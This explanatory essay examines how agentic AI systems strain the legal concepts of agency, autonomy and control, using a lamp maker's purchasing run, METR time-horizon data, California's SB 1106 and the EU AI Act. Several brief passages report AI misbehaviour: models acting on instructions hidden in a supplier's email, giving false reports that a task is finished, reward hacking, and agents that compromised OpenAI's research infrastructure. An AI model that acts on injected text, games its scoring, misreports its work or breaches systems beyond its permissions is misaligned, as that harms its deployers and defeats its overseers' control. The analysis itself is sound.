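# AI systems that plan and act over extended periods, and how they strain legal ideas of agency and control

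## What "agent" means in computing, philosophy and law

An agentic system is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal through many steps that it chooses itself, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. Businesses use these systems to write and deploy code, answer customers, book travel and buy goods, often without anyone reviewing each step. The law that governs the results developed around persons, who act and are responsible for what they do, and tools, which persons use. Much of the disagreement about where agentic systems belong is about the meaning of "agent", which computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers define differently, and of two related words, "autonomy" and "control".

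Suppose a small maker of bicycle lamps needs 5,000 aluminium housings. On Monday its purchasing manager tells an agentic system to find a supplier who can deliver by the end of the month for less than four euros each, and to place the order by Wednesday evening. The system searches trade directories and emails eleven firms. On Tuesday seven reply. The system drops one firm whose quality certificate has lapsed and asks two others for a better price. On Wednesday it accepts an offer, agrees to the seller's standard terms and pays a deposit. The manager set the goal, price limit and deadlines, but no person chose the eleven firms, wrote the emails or read the clause in the seller's terms that forbids cancellation.

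A chatbot given the same request would have listed suppliers and perhaps drafted an email, leaving the manager to do the rest. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, by a law professor and a computer scientist (Desai and Riedl, 2026), describes the novelty of the newer software as its ability to carry out what a chatbot could only suggest. A conventional purchasing program also places orders, but it follows steps set by a programmer, such as sending a standard form to an approved supplier whenever stock falls below 500. Its possible responses are finite, even if there are too many to test in full. A system that runs on a language model can produce any sentence as its next move, and Desai and Riedl see no clear limit to the actions that may follow.

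### The three senses

In computing, a system can count as an agent by meeting fairly modest conditions. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed about ten definitions then used by researchers, found no agreement and proposed their own. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program fails the last condition because its payslips do not normally affect its next input. It also lies dormant until someone runs it again. A thermostat qualifies because the heating it switches on changes the temperature it will read next. Franklin and Graesser accepted this odd result because they were defining the broadest class of agents, which also includes bacteria and people. An agent's "own agenda" may consist of goals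 supplied by its designer. The purchasing system easily qualifies, since the emails it sends on Monday bring replies that it reads on Tuesday. Meeting this definition does not imply that a system has a mind, has permission to act or bears responsibility.

Philosophers usually require more of an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception, going back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, on which an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. One event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. For example, someone may intentionally switch on a light and thereby unintentionally alert a burglar. Likewise, a human buyer may intentionally accept the offer for the housings and thereby unintentionally break a forgotten exclusivity deal with an older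 supplier. The most common theory of intentional action adds that mental states that make sense of the action, such as a desire for cheap housings and a belief that this firm sells them, must cause it in the right way.

Whether software can meet that requirement depends on what a belief or a desire is. Instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett think it is appropriate to ascribe mental states to something when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, so they have no obvious reason to deny them to the purchasing system. Realists require the right internal states, with the right content, and it is far from obvious that artificial systems have them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories allow systems built on language models to have beliefs and desires. It concedes that some functionalists may disagree, because these systems differ so much from humans internally. Experiments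 have not settled the matter. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats models' reports about themselves as weak evidence, and finds little evidence so far on what difference memory, tools and the ability to act would make.

Some philosophers use a less demanding notion, "minimal agency", which requires no mental states but does require metabolism, in the sense that the agent must keep itself in existence. A bacterium has minimal agency and the purchasing system does not, although both are agents by Franklin and Graesser's test, so the computing sense of "agent" is not simply a weaker version of the philosophical one.

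In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. The standard American reference, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), summarizes judge-made rules. It also requires that the agent act under the principal's control and that both agree to the arrangement. In practice, the law sometimes treats one person's actions as another's, as Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025) explains. If the lamp maker employed a human buyer, that buyer's signature could commit the company.

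Software does not fit this definition as lawyers now read it. Kleinberger (2011) writes that a legal agent may be a human being or an organisation, but never a machine or a computer program, even one that serves as a go-between. The *Restatement* also classes programs as instruments of the people who use them, but qualifies this with the words "at present". In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Kolt (2025) reads those words as leaving room for a different rule later, and lists scholars on both sides.

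Economists use the word more loosely still. In their "principal-agent problems", one party relies on another whose aims and information differ from its own, as shareholders rely on directors. Under the *Restatement*, however, directors are not the shareholders' agents in the legal sense. Kolt quotes an English judge, Lord Herschell, who was already complaining in 1897 that "No word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'".

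### Where arguments slide

This argument about the housings is invalid because it uses "agent" in two senses: the purchasing system is an agent, an agent's orders bind the principal, so the order binds the lamp maker. The first premise is true in computing and the second, with qualifications, is true in law. The conclusion may still be correct, because a court could hold that the company used the software to send an acceptance, much as it might use a web form. That reasoning needs no legal agent. The difference between the two routes matters if the system agrees to six euros apiece instead of four. Under agency law, a court would ask whether the agent had authority to pay that much, a question that doesn't arise if the software is treated like a web form.

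The same shift in meaning can also excuse the company. Someone could argue that the system chose the supplier, that whoever makes a choice is responsible for it, and that the system is therefore responsible and the lamp maker is not. Here "chose" first means that software selected among options, and then that a responsible person made a decision. Air Canada made a similar argument before a tribunal in British Columbia after its website chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected the defence in 2024. Desai and Riedl, who recount the case, worry that talking about software as if it were a person could lead to legal personality for software and shield the companies behind it from liability.

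A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by inferring that, because the system has no intentions, it is a tool like any other and its user controls what it does. Even if the system has no intentions, whether the user controls it is a factual question about how the software behaves. The manager, for example, never saw the clause against cancellation.

Technical writing makes it easy to confuse these senses. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the computing sense when it distinguishes an agent from a fixed workflow by a repeated cycle of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome. It then defines agency as including the ability to "form intentions". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also defines agency through intention, but a footnote limits intention to an impetus for action, whatever its source. In a criminal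 trial, intention means much more than that.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that an AI system of this kind serves another party's objectives and "in that functional sense" mirrors the legal concept of an agent. The analogy is fair, since a human buyer and a purchasing system raise similar questions about vague instructions and about what the seller is entitled to assume. But the paper also claims that the system's actions have legal consequences in the same way as a human agent's. Similar function cannot establish this without a legal rule that attaches those consequences. Desai and Riedl draw only the analogy, using the law of agency as a list of harms to avoid. They look largely to software engineering for the remedies, reasoning that software can neither consent to a relationship nor fear a penalty.

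### Autonomy, agency and control

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs a system to run without its user's involvement. Agency is the capacity to act, and it depends heavily on the tools the system can use. A program that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. One that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Because autonomy is a design decision on this view, even a very capable system can have little of it. The essay ranks autonomy in five levels by the role left to the user, and the order for the housings could run at any of them.

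| User's role | How the order for the housings would go | What the manager can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The manager plans the search; the system looks up firms or drafts emails on request | Direct every step |
| Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan; the manager telephones firms while the system compares quotes | Edit the plan or take over the system's work |
| Consultant | The system leads, and asks whether price or speed matters more | Give feedback, pause the work, ask for changes |
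| Approver | The system prepares the order and waits | Approve or refuse the order |
| Observer | The system orders and pays | Watch, and step in if something looks wrong |

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably because autonomy is the only component of agency its experiments varied. That is reasonable for an experiment, but citing the results as findings about agency in general claims more than was tested.

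Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, separate agency from autonomy and define agency as what a system can perceive and affect. Their scale runs from reasoning over supplied text to taking actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. Whether an action can be undone, they point out, depends on the action and not on who authorised it. A draft order that the manager can still edit sits lower on the scale than an order with a deposit paid, and the manager's approval does not make the deposit any easier to recover. They also argue that agency and autonomy constrain each other in practice, since the less a person is there to catch mistakes, the narrower the range of actions a system can handle reliably. One of their examples, which resembles the lamp maker's case, is a system that carries out every step of a procurement process while a person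 watches but approves nothing. They rate that combination of high agency and high autonomy the hardest to deploy, for legal as well as technical reasons.

Control concerns who can direct, correct or stop a system. A system may run for days unaided and still be under someone's authority. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a system as autonomous only if no principal retains authority over it, regardless of whether it can operate without help. The purchasing system is not autonomous by that test, because the lamp maker can withdraw the task at any time. Feng and colleagues' test puts the same system, with the manager only observing, at the top of the scale. Both definitions are coherent, so a contract or statute that uses "autonomous" without specifying which it means could mean either.

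Control is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean the right to intervene or the practical ability to do so. If the deposit goes out at three in the morning, the manager has every right to stop it but no real chance to. Some gap of this kind is normal even with human agents. The *Restatement*, in a comment that Kolt quotes, accepts that a principal's control over a human agent is incomplete in practice, because no human agent is an automaton. *Mind The Gap* (2026) disputes the further claim that the software holds the missing control, and criticises a Singaporean framework under which the "AI system has full control" once humans are out of the loop. The paper argues that no AI system has control in a deliberative sense, and that regulators who think otherwise will examine the model when they should be auditing the developer's decisions about which operations to permit and which outside services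 to connect. That is sound advice about where to look for a responsible person, but people can still lose the ability to intervene in time, even if the software has gained nothing that should be called control.

### The parties and the legal terms

At least four parties may have a stake in the order for the housings. The developer built the AI model or the product around it, and there are several developers if different companies built the two. EU law calls the developer the provider. The deployer, here the lamp maker, put the system to work in an organisation or service. The user, here the purchasing manager, gave it the task. An affected third party is anyone else the run affects, here the seller or a rival firm that reserved stock because of an encouraging email. One person can hold several of these roles, as when a sole trader sets up a system and then instructs it.

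Computer scientists' theory of agents has mostly concerned the software and the person who specifies its objective. Desai and Riedl count the neglect of third parties among its main gaps, because the law of agency exists partly to protect people who deal with a principal through someone else. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI", so an agentic system that calls on another is that system's user. A court looking for someone to pay compensation then has to trace the request back to a person.

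That person must be a legal person, meaning a human being or an entity such as a company that can hold rights and duties, own property and be sued. The lamp maker is a legal person, but its purchasing system is not. A contract is an agreement that the law will enforce, and the order for the housings is meant to be one. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured party can claim compensation. If the system falsely told other buyers that one of the eleven firms was insolvent, that firm might have a claim in tort.

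Most torts require some fault. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care where the law requires it. The lamp maker might be negligent if it gave the system unlimited access to its bank account and never checked the payments. Strict liability makes someone responsible for harm without proof of fault, and many countries apply it to manufacturers of defective products. Criminal law usually requires more than carelessness, and for most serious offences the prosecution must prove criminal intent, a guilty state of mind such as purpose or knowledge. If the system got its low price by promising a seller's employee a private payment, a prosecutor would need to find a person who meant that to happen or knew that it would.

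## How an agentic system plans and acts over a long run

An agentic system has two parts, a language model and the ordinary software around it. The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an email or pay a deposit by itself. The surrounding software, which engineers call orchestration code or a scaffold, passes the model's output to tools and returns the results to the model, which produces its next output. This cycle is called the execution loop. A run is everything the system does between receiving a goal and stopping. A run like the order for the lamp housings may repeat the loop hundreds of times.

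*Mind The Gap* argues that this loop, not the quality of the model, separates an agentic system from a chatbot. On its account, a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older model with a loop and the power to change a database has a great deal. The paper also rejects "levels" of autonomy, arguing that a system either has a loop or lacks one. That goes too far, because one loop may pause before every payment while another never pauses. The five user roles that Feng and colleagues distinguish describe this difference.

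### The parts of the loop and who sets them

The manager, as the user, sets the goal. The model receives it together with standing instructions, often called a system prompt, which the manager may never have seen. The developer usually writes some of these, such as a rule against revealing personal data, and the deployer adds others, such as a preference for European suppliers. If a supplier later complains about something the system wrote, it matters whether the manager, the developer or the deployer asked for it. Possibly none of them did, because the developer's training also shapes the model's behaviour in ways that nobody wrote down as a rule.

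The model then drafts a plan to search the directories, write to promising firms, compare the quotes and place an order. Nobody sets this plan in advance. Some products let the user see and correct it, but the plan is only text, so the model may depart from it at any later step.

To carry out the first item, the model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. A call to the email tool, for example, might include a supplier's address and a message. The orchestration code reads the call and executes it if the system's permissions allow. The model writes the call during the run, but people have already decided which calls can succeed. The developer chooses the tools the product supports, and the deployer connects the accounts and sets limits on them. Either may also confine the system to a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep programs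 away from other machines and files.

Instructions and permissions constrain a system in different ways. If the lamp maker writes "never pay more than €25,000" into the standing instructions, the model will probably comply, but that depends on how it interprets them. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June and saw it occasionally misinterpret nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. The lamp maker could also have its bank cap payments from the account at €25,000, and a larger payment would then fail whatever the model produced. *Mind The Gap* doesn't distinguish between the two when it describes a system's purpose as strictly bound by its system prompt and its tools.

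The result of a tool call often depends on someone outside the arrangement. Seven suppliers replied on Tuesday, and the developer, the lamp maker and the manager had no control over what they wrote. Replies and instructions both reach the model as text, so it can mistake a sentence in a supplier's email for an instruction and act on it. The model then uses the result to revise its plan. For instance, it drops the firm with the lapsed certificate, a step nobody could have planned on Monday.

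A model keeps nothing from one turn of the loop to the next unless the orchestration code supplies it again. A long run can produce more text than the model can take in at once, so the code may condense older material into a summary or store it in files that the model can search. The developer designs the method, but nobody decides beforehand what a particular summary will leave out. Suppose the manager mentioned on Monday that an older supplier has an exclusivity deal. If Tuesday night's summary keeps the price limit but omits that remark, the system will order on Wednesday as if the manager had never made it, even though the remark is still in the log of the run.

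A run ends when the model reports that it has finished, when it reaches a limit set by the developer or deployer, or when a person interrupts it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests that limit each run's time and number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The model generates its report of having finished like any other output, so the report may be false. METR's reviewers check for "reward hacks", in which a system satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task. A business has no such reviewer unless the deployer appoints one.

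A single company can take over several of these decisions. *Mind The Gap* gives the example of a deployer that downloads a freely available model, builds its own loop around it and connects it to a live database. The company that trained the model then does not control the tools, the limits or the memory. The deployer has done much of what a developer normally does, which complicates any law that assigns duties by role.

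### Four features that come in degrees

Before such products were common, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, described what makes one system more agentic than another. They declined to draw a line between agents and other software and named four features that increase agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without a concrete specification of how to reach it.
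- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or to which it makes predictions over a long period.

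To review the research literature with a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the relevant works, reads them and compiles the notes. A more agentic system receives only the topic and carries out these steps itself, and the user may not be able to specify which papers count as relevant. A factory robot may work for months without an operator and still have no agency in this sense, because it performs one prescribed task and affects only the product in front of it.

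The order for the housings has all four features, and different people could reduce each of them. The manager could reduce underspecification by naming three approved suppliers. The lamp maker could make the impact less direct by requiring a signature before any order goes out. Goal-directedness and planning depend more on how the developer trains and designs the system. A system that pursues the lowest price may neglect something nobody quantified, such as whether the seller usually delivers on time, and it may do so through a series of decisions that each look sensible alone.

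Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They also insisted that calling a system agentic shifts no moral responsibility from people to software. These positions are compatible because, in their comparison, an employer can be responsible for negligent hiring without having controlled everything the employee did. A system can score high on all four features and still do its task badly, and small failings add up over a long run.

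### The arithmetic of length

Suppose a run needs n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the run succeeds only if every step does. The run then succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that gets 99 steps in 100 right would fail most runs of 100 steps. Its chance of completing a run without error falls below one half at 69 steps. If it got 999 steps in 1,000 right, that point would come at 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows runs about ten times longer with the same chance of success, which is one reason modest gains in reliability can greatly increase the length of work a system completes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) is consistent with this, reporting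 that the systems of that time seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system never repairs them, but neither assumption holds for long in practice. When a supplier writes back that the drawing was missing, for example, the system can send it again. If the system notices and corrects a share r of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). With p at 0.99 and r at 0.9, that rate is 0.999, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

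However, a system can only repair a mistake it detects, and some mistakes give no sign that anything is wrong. If the system misreads a diameter on Monday and copies it into all eleven emails, the suppliers will quote for the wrong part. Every later step may then go well, and the lamp maker will still end up with 5,000 useless housings. Other mistakes are discovered too late, for example after the deposit has been paid. A repair rate measured on software, where a failed test reveals an error within seconds, may therefore be a poor guide to the repair rate in purchasing.

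Mistakes also cluster by task. METR found that on tasks taking a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a system running on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR launches six runs per task, so if each run were a fair coin toss, all six would succeed on only about one task in 64. Much of the risk evidently comes from the particular task rather than from bad luck spread evenly over the steps. A deployer who repeats a failed run may therefore get the same failure again.

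### Measuring how long a task is

Counting steps is a poor way to compare systems, because one system may write a program in a single step and another in twenty. METR instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks under roughly the same conditions as the AI systems. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time. It then runs a model on the tasks and, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out, fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

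P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b determines how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. For illustration, let h be 12 hours and b be 1. The model would then reach 80% success on tasks of three hours and 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80%. It does not publish one for 99%, since that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A company that lets software place binding orders would presumably care most about the figure that is missing.

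The horizon measures difficulty, though people often misread it as the time a system can work unattended. Systems usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than a person would. Repetition does not lengthen a task, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The purchasing run lasts three calendar days, but most of that time is spent waiting for replies, and a human buyer might do the work in an afternoon.

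The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, require no background knowledge of a particular company, and have answers that a program can score. METR found that systems did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole.

Statisticians have questioned the estimates of AI time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The human times are also uncertain, especially for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its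 collection to 228 tasks in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous re-analysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is more reliable than any single estimate, because the time in which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation.

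### What systems completed in 2026

As horizons grew, the existing tasks became too short to measure them reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because so few tasks were long enough to separate the best models. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, it tested Claude Mythos 5 on its 38 hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities, though it still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several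 weeks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that required judgment. When models were asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

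Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work rather than from artificial tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from November, covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to agentic systems. OpenAI estimates that in October the systems completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

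The averages cover tasks with very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate for monitoring the training of models, but only 25% for writing the complex code that runs them afterwards. Some figures also count tasks completed with human help. In OpenAI's figures for January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The October figure of 46% counts only work that the systems finished alone.

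Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such company data that the benchmarks badly mislead. Naam compares a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September with an OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, for the tasks its systems completed in-house 80% of the time. But the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from scores on other tests, not a METR measurement. Some of the tasks researchers delegate may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses. The size of the gap is therefore doubtful, but its direction agrees with METR's own results on messy work and with Hong (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tried six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

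Almost all of this evidence concerns software and research, so a company that uses an agentic system for purchasing cannot infer the system's reliability from these figures. It would have to test the system on purchasing tasks.

### What this gives the law to work with

Nobody writes the steps of a run in advance. The developer tests the model and builds the loop, but the model composes the email to the seventh supplier during the run. *Mind The Gap* concludes that all the intermediate actions are inherently unforeseeable to the original developer. That is true of the exact wording, but the kind of event is foreseeable, because anyone who connects a purchasing system to an email account can expect it to write to suppliers and sometimes to misstate something.

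The same request can also lead to different actions. Models commonly choose each piece of text partly at random from the likely continuations, and one different word in an early email may bring a different reply, which changes the system's later actions. Suppliers may also sell their stock or raise their prices between runs. Running the system again after a dispute will therefore not reliably reproduce what it did. A court that wants to know why the system chose one seller will depend on the log of the original run, if the deployer kept one.

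A system's permissions usually allow more than its task requires. The manager wanted messages sent to a few metalworking firms, but with an ordinary email account the system can write to anybody, and the same login may give it access to the company's contracts and customer lists. The lamp maker can restrict that access, though this makes the system somewhat less convenient to use, and technical barriers can fail. Help Net Security reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

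Finally, a run can change things outside the computer before anyone checks it. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's systems worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October, and for more than two thirds of the researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four systems at once. Nobody can read every step at that volume. A developer can make the system stop before consequential steps. Anthropic describes its model Claude diagnosing a broken data pipeline, repairing and testing it, and then asking an engineer whether to put the repair into service. The lamp maker's system had no such stop, so the seller may already have cut the aluminium by the time the manager reads about the order on Thursday morning.

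## How statutes and regulators define these systems

As of late 2026, no binding law in the European Union or the United States appears to define "agentic AI". In March, *Mind The Gap* found no widely adopted definition in major treaties or statutes anywhere. American e-commerce statutes define the older term "electronic agent" broadly enough to include an ordinary web shop. For now, legislators' general definitions of artificial intelligence cover agentic systems, but they also cover much software that raises none of the same problems.

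### California's unfinished definition

California came close to enacting a definition of agentic AI in the summer of 2026. Senator Christopher Cabaldon's bill, SB 1106, would have required the state's emergency office to include agentic AI in its recommendations on threats to critical infrastructure, and would have added these systems to an annual inventory of software used by state agencies. It placed no new duties on private companies. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, told legislators that the definition would be the first in any federal or state law.

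*SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, compares four versions. The June text covered only "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose output is partly random. The system also had to be able to break up or delegate a multistep objective, take actions such as making purchases, and reach beyond its own network or command shell. The Center objected that "stochastic" describes today's language models and would exempt other agentic systems that are just as risky. The term is also weak because developers can switch off most of the randomness in a language model. A company's purchasing system might then fall outside the law through a change of settings, even though it could still spend money.

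The Center also objected to requiring all three capabilities. Its own version required only one of them, but it also required "multiple coordinated AI agents", so it would not have covered a purchasing system working alone. The committee's staff outlined a simpler text covering "one or more agents" that can break down tasks, adapt to changing conditions and select or execute actions.

The version that went into the bill came from Cabaldon and described a system that divides up or delegates multistep goals, can act in the world, and adjusts its behaviour "based on results rather than waiting for user instruction or consent". That fits the purchasing system when the manager only watches. If the manager must approve the order, the fit is less clear, because the system adjusts its search on its own but waits for consent before it buys. The drafting was also unfinished, as the list of actions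 ended with "operating outside its own" and no noun followed.

A committee held SB 1106 on 13 August, according to the legislative tracker GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026). The session ended on 31 August, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), so the bill's definition did not become law. In September, California enacted SB 1159, which GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) describes as excluding AI systems from the meaning of "person" in several acts, including the one on access to public records. Other proposals, such as the AI AGENT Act, have not yet become law.

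### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The system may show "adaptiveness after deployment", and its objectives may be explicit or implicit. It must infer from its input how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can affect a physical or virtual environment.

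The purchasing system easily meets this definition. The word "may" means the system would qualify even if it never adapted. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that an AI agent satisfies every element. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes a similar view. It acknowledges that "AI agent" has no legal definition but calls the existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents". The Commission describes its thinking as preliminary.

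The definition also covers a trained program that ranks job applicants, so it brings agentic systems under the Act without distinguishing them from other AI. The duties depend mainly on what a system is for. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that most of the substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, as well as systems for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment. Buying lamp housings is not on the list. The Act may therefore attach far fewer duties to a program that can commit a company to contracts and pay deposits than to one that can only rank applicants. That makes sense in a law meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but the Act's main distinction has little to do with how independently software acts.

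An amending law has postponed the high-risk duties. Those for listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Other rules in the Act already apply to agentic systems. It prohibits harmful manipulation and, since 2 August 2026, has required transparency from systems that interact with people. The European Commission (2026) named AI agents alongside chatbots when it announced guidelines on the transparency rules. The developer of a purchasing system that emails suppliers' sales staff must therefore design it so that the staff learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Under the Act, the Commission also considers autonomy and tool use when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a finding that brings extra duties for the model's provider.

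### Who is the provider of a home-made system?

Suppose the lamp maker builds its own system by downloading a freely available model, putting an execution loop around it and giving it write access to the live database of stock, orders and customers. *Mind The Gap* argues that the Act's separation of provider and deployer no longer holds in such a case.

A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out that one company can be both. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a lamp maker that builds an internal tool on another company's model is probably both the provider and the deployer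 of that system. The company that trained the model is the provider of the model. Whether an unnamed internal tool goes into service under the lamp maker's "own name" is open to some argument.

*Mind The Gap* bases its conclusion partly on a description of the provider as the creator of the underlying model, which leaves out system developers. It also criticizes the Act for lacking a clear framework for attributing liability for what the combined system does. The Act does lack one, but it mainly assigns regulatory duties. If the system deletes a customer's order, the customer's claim for compensation depends on other law.

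Adding a loop probably does not make the lamp maker the provider of a new model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats parameters, the numbers a model acquires in training, as part of the model, and a component that only retrieves data as outside it. By that reasoning, the loop and the database connection change the system but not the model. The paper does not settle how much retraining would create a new model.

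A deployer can also take on a provider's duties under Article 25. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, list three ways this can happen: putting one's name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The third could apply if the lamp maker bought a general office assistant and used it to rank job applicants. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

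Even when the provider has been identified, it may be unable to do what the Act requires. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 to discuss such problems. One system may combine a model, orchestration software, plug-ins, memory and sub-agents from different contributors, and legal duties attach to roles that "do not map cleanly" onto that arrangement. For example, if another firm runs the database plug-in, that firm may hold the logs that the lamp maker needs to find out why an order disappeared.

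Splitting a task among sub-agents does not keep a system out of the high-risk category. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) explains that the draft guidelines classify AI agents and the decision-making system they feed as a single system.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If the lamp maker built its own system, it would have to write these documents itself. The intended use need not be a list of steps. "Buying components from European suppliers" is a clear purpose however the system goes about it. This counts against the argument in *Mind The Gap* that the concept of intended purpose breaks down because nobody can specify the system's steps in advance.

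Very broad purposes cause more difficulty. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help if the advertising promotes it. *Regulating AI Agents* calls this "much-needed clarity". The guidelines could greatly affect developers who advertise an assistant for any office task, since office tasks include screening job applicants. However, they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

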